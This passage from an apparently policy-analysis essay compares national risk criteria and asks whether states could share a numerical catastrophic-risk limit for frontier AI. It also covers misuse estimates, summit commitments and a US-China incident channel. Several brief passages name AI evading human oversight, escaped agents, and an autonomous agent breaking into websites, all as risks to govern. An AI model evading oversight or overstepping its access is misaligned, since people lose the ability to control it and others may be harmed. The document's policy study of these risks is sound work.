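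### First attempts to calculate the risk

SaferAI has tried to answer the complaint that nobody can estimate the risk by building nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. The calculation multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An example with invented figures shows the principle:

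- Without AI, 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million: 50 × 4 × 0.02 × $5 million = $20 million a year.
- With AI, each group makes 8 attempts and 3% succeed: 50 × 8 × 0.03 × $5 million = $60 million a year.

AI has added $40 million a year, an amount a regulator could compare with a limit. The breakdown also shows that doubling the attempts alone would have added $20 million, so safeguards that made the model less useful for automating attacks might achieve more than safeguards against any one technique.

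To find the real values, SaferAI first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI. It then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tests of a given difficulty. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between. This method links a measurable ability to an amount of harm, which is the second step that Koessler and colleagues called for.

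The link is still weak. SaferAI used only two sets of tests, and some experts thought the tasks had little to do with the attack step they were supposed to judge. The models also treat the quantities as independent, although a profitable kind of attack would draw more attackers, and heavy losses would lead companies to improve their defences. Asking experts to estimate the total damage directly is a reasonable alternative, since they might allow for such reactions. SaferAI argues that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, whereas narrow questions show where they disagree. Each approach could be used to check the other, but SaferAI hasn't yet compared them.

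Cybercrime risk is the easiest to calculate because attacks are common and their costs are partly known. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control over AI systems, the danger behind Russell's figure. The strictest proposed threshold therefore applies to the harm that analysts are least able to calculate.

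## Could states share one catastrophic-risk target for frontier AI?

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries promised to help identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe. They gave no probability, and later agreements, including the one the United States and China reached in September 2026, contain none either. If governments wanted to add one, their criteria for industrial risk would suggest very different numbers. For an event that killed all eight billion people alive, Britain's limit on individual risk would allow a probability of 10⁻⁴ a year, while the Dutch group-risk line would allow about 10⁻²³.

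Dutch officials drew their line for filling stations, and HSE chose its figures for factories and power stations. Nobody wrote these criteria for such an event. Extending them to AI shows how much the national traditions differ, but the results are not serious proposals for a limit.

### The national criteria at eight billion deaths

An event that killed everyone would kill each person with certainty, so each person's individual risk would equal the yearly probability of the event. The figures for individual risk therefore carry over unchanged: 10⁻⁴ for the British limit, 10⁻⁶ for the Dutch limit and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the American goal for prompt deaths near a reactor. For societal risk, the number of deaths goes into the formula for each line:

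- Dutch group-risk line: 10⁻³ / (8 × 10⁹)² = 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.
- Line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point at 50 deaths: 0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year.

For smaller catastrophes, we also have to assume who is at risk. If an attack kills 1,000 people who could be anywhere in the world, the average person's annual risk is the number of such attacks per year × 1,000 / (8 × 10⁹). A limit of 10⁻⁶ per year would allow eight of these attacks a year.

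| Criterion | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limit, individual risk | 800 a year | 0.8 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Dutch limit, individual risk | 8 a year | 8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| American goal, individual risk | 4 a year | 4 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Slope −1 through the British point | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Dutch group-risk line | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

The first three rows show that individual risk is the wrong measure for most AI catastrophes. It works for a chemical plant because the same few people live nearby. If the victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's risk is tiny, and a limit on individual risk permits a massacre every few weeks. Even for extinction the limits look odd, since a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year means 8,000 deaths a year on average.

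The two lines do take account of the size of the event, but the ratio between them is ten times the number of deaths. They therefore differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at eight billion deaths. The Dutch figure for extinction corresponds to one event in a period more than four trillion times the age of the universe.

Germany has no numerical limit that could be extended to frontier AI. France has a risk grid, but its top severity class starts at just over ten people in the zone where an accident would kill 5% of those exposed. An explosion that threatened one street would therefore be in the same row as an event that killed everyone. If the estimated frequency were below 10⁻⁵ a year, a prefect could let an existing site keep operating, provided the operator took every reasonable measure.

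These gaps would matter less if the risk were as high as some people in the industry believe. Stuart Russell's comparison with reactor meltdowns implies an extinction risk of about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit and far above every other figure in the last column. A government that accepted this estimate could conclude that the risk was too high without settling the slope of a line. But the estimate is an opinion, and governments that doubted it would still have to argue about the criteria.

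### Models, developers and the world

Suppose states agreed on 10⁻⁶ a year, and ten developers each had five models in use. The total risk could reach 5 × 10⁻⁵ if the number applied to each model, or 10⁻⁵ if it applied to each developer. Only a worldwide limit would hold the total at 10⁻⁶. These sums assume that the risks are separate, and the total would be lower if all the models gave attackers much the same help. The choice can change the total by a factor of 50, a quarter of the 200-fold gap between the British limit and the American goal.

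People who live near one chemical plant seldom live near many others, so a limit for each plant roughly describes their risk. Every AI model could affect everyone, so only a limit on the world total would describe a person's risk. If states divided that total by TU Delft's formula for group risk, each new AI developer would reduce the allowance of the existing ones, which would give them and their governments a reason to keep newcomers out. If every state received an equal share, most would have no use for theirs, while the United States and China would each have to fit all their companies into one share.

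A yearly limit also raises the question of how to treat old models. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take them back. After five years of such releases, models from all five years could still be in use, and a limit on the risk from each new model would not limit their combined risk.

### Deliberate misuse

Accident statistics do not cover deliberate harm, and the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals. Governments would find it harder to leave misuse out of an AI target, because it is one of their main concerns. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives two examples of severe risk: AI that helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named similar topics for talks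 with China, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

An invented example shows how strict the industrial lines would be for misuse. Suppose five groups a year try to make a biological weapon that would kill 1,000 people. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 1.5% chance with the help of a certain model. The model adds

5 × 0.005 = 0.025 attacks a year,

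or one every 40 years. That is 2,500 times what the line through the British point allows at 1,000 deaths and 25 million times what the Dutch line allows. To meet the Dutch line, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. No experiment could detect so small an increase.

The number of groups is the least certain figure. Intelligence agencies keep their estimates secret, and the number may rise once attackers hear what a model can do. States could avoid sharing secrets by setting the target per attempt, as a maximum increase in an attacker's chance of success. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon when it deploys a system. Testers could at least partly measure larger increases by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. But a target per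 attempt would not limit the number of attempts, and a cheap, widely available model could lead to many more.

States' own attacks are harder still to include. The Seoul ministers mentioned only non-state actors in their passage on weapons. A government that uses AI in cyberattacks will not want those attacks counted towards a limit, but its targets will. In November 2026, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

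### What governments have agreed so far

The Netherlands, Britain, the United States, Germany and France all joined the Seoul statement. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers wanted to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify when a model's risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They listed a model's capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and the setting in which people use it as possible criteria. Officials could accept these criteria whether they assess risk by scenario, as in Germany, or by probability, as in the Netherlands.

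The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's summary of a workshop held during that summit, experts were still asking how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what should happen when somebody crosses a threshold.

*Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (The Star, 2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from the leading AI companies, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on prohibitions, or red lines, for AI. Their appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has since gained more signatories, among them professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories want an international agreement by the end of 2026 that holds all developers to "shared thresholds". The organisers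 define a red line as something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and they attach no probabilities. One of their examples is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which they say the United States and China have already accepted in principle. They don't endorse any particular line and would leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

The organisers argue that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. UN officials have been sympathetic. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk asked for agreed red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council. Governments have offered less. Several supported independent assessments of AI models, covering malicious use and loss of control, at a remote meeting called by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November 2026. Seven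 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the text. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain plans to promote international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In September, however, during President Xi's visit to Washington, Trump had agreed to set up a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents. The White House account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese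 state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks an important pathway but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which is close to the opposite of Trump's position.

Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. States could hardly apply a shared limit without shared tests, though agreeing on tests would not by itself give them a limit.

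### A binding limit

The Netherlands and China already hold authorities or companies to a limit on the probability of death, so a binding limit for AI could fit most easily into their legal traditions. The best international precedent is the dose limit for radiation, which European Union law makes binding on every member state. An inspector can check a radiation dose on a worker's badge, but the probability of an AI catastrophe would come from a calculation, probably by the company that wants to release the model. In the European benchmark on the ammonia store, even expert teams with no such interest disagreed widely about the risk from that one site. Under a binding limit, each government would have to trust its rivals' calculations or send inspectors into rivals' laboratories.

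Germany's Constitutional Court made the classic objection in the Kalkar case, that fixed rules fall behind knowledge. Its judgment left parliament free to set a number, but a minister would have to defend a law that appeared to permit a small chance of extinction. British officials would object that their statute contains no probability and that a company below a limit should still have to do more to reduce risk. The NRC has declined since 1986 to define adequate protection as a number. Trump's statement in Shenzhen rules out a treaty limit for now.

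Recent talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it can be for states to agree even on a limit without numbers. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules for machines that can kill without human control. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed only to work on a possible accord for two more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, although most countries wanted a treaty. The 2025 call's organisers had listed a ban on such weapons as an example of a red line that could win broad international support.

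The comparison with autonomous weapons may be too pessimistic, because armies want those weapons, whereas no government wants a catastrophe. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, distinguishes the diplomacy of military AI from that of AI in general. But a binding limit on catastrophic risk would also restrict the companies that governments are relying on to stay ahead, so a similar objection would apply.

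### A common goal with national methods

The precedent for a shared target is the International Atomic Energy Agency's advice on reactors. According to Özcan, many of the agency's standards are non-binding and general so that national authorities can adapt them to local conditions. A similar standard for frontier AI might recommend keeping the yearly probability of a defined catastrophe below some figure and let each state choose how to estimate that probability.

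This form suits the most countries. The American safety goals and the Dutch group-risk line already work this way. Britain's ONR uses figures to decide when its inspectors should press for further safety improvements. Even in Germany, Berg, who opposed rigid criteria for reactors, preferred a target to a boundary. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the November meeting with Macron that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which a common goal would allow.

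China might object that a non-binding goal is weaker than what it demands of its own chemical plants. People in countries without AI developers would have a stronger complaint, because they would bear the risk with no regulator able to enforce the goal and no say in the method. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, and an international goal would hardly meet it.

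Differences in national methods could also make a shared goal meaningless. Nuclear regulators who agree on core damage still define a large release so differently that their figures differ by a factor of 100. With AI, one government could count only biological attacks and apply the goal to each model, while another counted every kind of catastrophe and applied it to the whole industry. Both could claim to have met 10⁻⁶. States would therefore have to agree on which harms to count, what unit the goal applies to and what baseline to use before they agreed on a number. They would also have to publish their estimates so that others could question them, as members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety do every three years.

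They would also need to be clear about whether the goal is legally binding. Özcan describes American operators as required to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴, but the NRC uses that figure as a benchmark and does not withdraw licences from plants that exceed it. If specialists who compare countries can mistake a goal for a limit, diplomats can too, and a government that expected a limit may later accuse another of cheating.

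### A ceiling and a duty to reduce risk further

Under the British approach, states would agree on a maximum risk and require developers to keep reducing the risk below it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. France has a similar duty for accidents in the middle of its grid, and China has one for societal risk. Germany's highest standard for reactors similarly requires the probability of an accident to be as low as possible. The United States would be the main objector. The NRC has proposed to drop the corresponding duty for radiation, and its backfit rule requires it to justify further safety improvements.

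The duty has a particular problem with extinction, which the British arithmetic makes visible. Suppose a safety measure would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, it would be worth

10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ × £2 million = £16 billion a year.

With the proportion factor of 10 that the nuclear industry uses near the upper boundary, a company might have to spend £160 billion a year on it. HSE does not excuse a company from taking a measure because the company can't afford it.

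The lower boundary causes the opposite problem. British regulators normally stop pressing for reductions once a risk is below 10⁻⁶, but halving a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would still be worth £8 billion a year. For eliminating the remaining risk to be worth only £1 million a year, the boundary would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. States that adopted the British scheme would need new numbers for both boundaries, and would again face the wide gap between existing criteria.

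Governments would also disagree about what counts as a cost. Lord Justice Asquith's test weighs money, time and trouble, and for an AI company the time would be months of delay. An American official who believes the country's lead in AI protects it would count delay as a danger in itself. Developers would also count the medical discoveries that delay might postpone, but HSE would leave that kind of benefit to ministers.

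This form is attractive because it does not rely entirely on the risk estimate. A company that estimated its risk at 10⁻⁹ would still have to explain why it had not adopted a cheap safeguard that its competitors use. This would help most with misuse, because an inspector can judge a safeguard against theft or dangerous requests without knowing how many attackers there are.

### A share of the risk people already face

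Several countries have justified their numerical risk criteria by comparing them with existing risks, even though they use the numbers differently. A common percentage of existing risk might seem easier to agree on than a common probability.

| Precedent | Existing risk a year | Share | Result a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor goal | 5 × 10⁻⁴, fatal accidents | 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dutch limit | 10⁻⁴, deaths in the healthiest age group | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
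| Chinese limit, new plant near a school | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, deaths in the healthiest age group | 0.08% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| German railway principle | 2 × 10⁻⁴, natural deaths at ages 5 to 15 | 5% | 10⁻⁵ |

The results differ by a factor of about 30, which is small compared with the gap between the F-N lines. But if China and the Netherlands adopted the same percentage, China's allowance would be 3.6 times higher because its baseline, the death rate among its healthiest children, is higher. Different allowances make some sense for a factory inside one country but none for an event that would kill both populations, so states would have to choose one baseline for the world. Poorer countries might also prefer to compare AI with the dangers they already face. Goldberg notes that governments in developed and developing countries perceive the risks of AI very differently.

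All four shares are also based on one person's chance of dying, so they don't account for how many people die in the same event. States could instead base a share on how often catastrophes already occur. If epidemics that kill a million people occur once in 50 years, a share of 0.1% would allow AI to cause such an event with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is 2,000 times the probability allowed by the line through the British point.

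The only evidence for estimating the natural risk of human extinction is that humans have survived for about 300,000 years. By the same reasoning as for 1,000 tanks without a burst, the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is probably below 3 / 300,000, or 10⁻⁵. A 0.1% share of that probability would be at most 10⁻⁸ a year, which is the upper end of the range Russell proposed from a quite different starting point. The record is biased, since nobody would be here to examine it if humans had gone extinct, and it excludes dangers that people have created, such as nuclear war. Still, the natural extinction rate is a more relevant comparison for extinction than the death rate of ten-year-olds.

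American negotiators would recognise the method, and Dutch and Chinese negotiators the reasoning. A German court might ask why any added risk was tolerable if a developer could reduce it. Every state would need to fix the baseline at a particular date. Otherwise, if AI made cyberattacks more common, the baseline would rise, and so would the permitted addition.

### Shared requirements without a number

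States could instead agree on what developers must do. Governments already accept one such requirement across borders, the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. German planners take a similar approach when they assume a hole of standard size to assess leaks. For AI, the shared scenario might be an attacker with basic scientific training who has a stolen copy of a model, and the requirement would be that safeguards against theft withstand a specified attack. Such a rule can cover deliberate misuse without an estimate of how often people will attempt it.

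Germany could readily accept this form, and Britain already relies mostly on good practice. The NRC kept its older engineering rules when it adopted its goals. Dutch officials might miss the number, but since 2024 their attention areas have depended on what an accident could do, regardless of how likely it is. The commitments Macron announced in November, such as independent assessments and a way to interrupt a model, are early, voluntary versions of this form.

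The same traditions also supply the objections. The Kalkar judges' objection to detailed rules would be stronger for AI, which changes faster than reactors. The British Taskforce would warn of another ratchet. Nobody would know how much danger remained, either. Assuming that an attacker has basic training rather than a doctorate requires a judgement about which attackers are likely, and other states would find that judgement hard to dispute without a number.

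Trump and Xi have already tried a rule without a number. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that both sides agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. For example, one government might accept a soldier approving a hundred targets an hour, while the other might not.

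The incident channel would need its own threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. He suggests one trigger could be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

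A threshold of this kind could include a number, such as a count of deaths or a sum of money, which the two governments could check against actual events. It would also begin to supply the incident data that AI lacks. Reports of escaped agents might serve the same purpose for loss of control as counts of near misses do for air traffic. They would be less useful for judging the risk from a terrorist with a pathogen, who may give no warning. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows at present.
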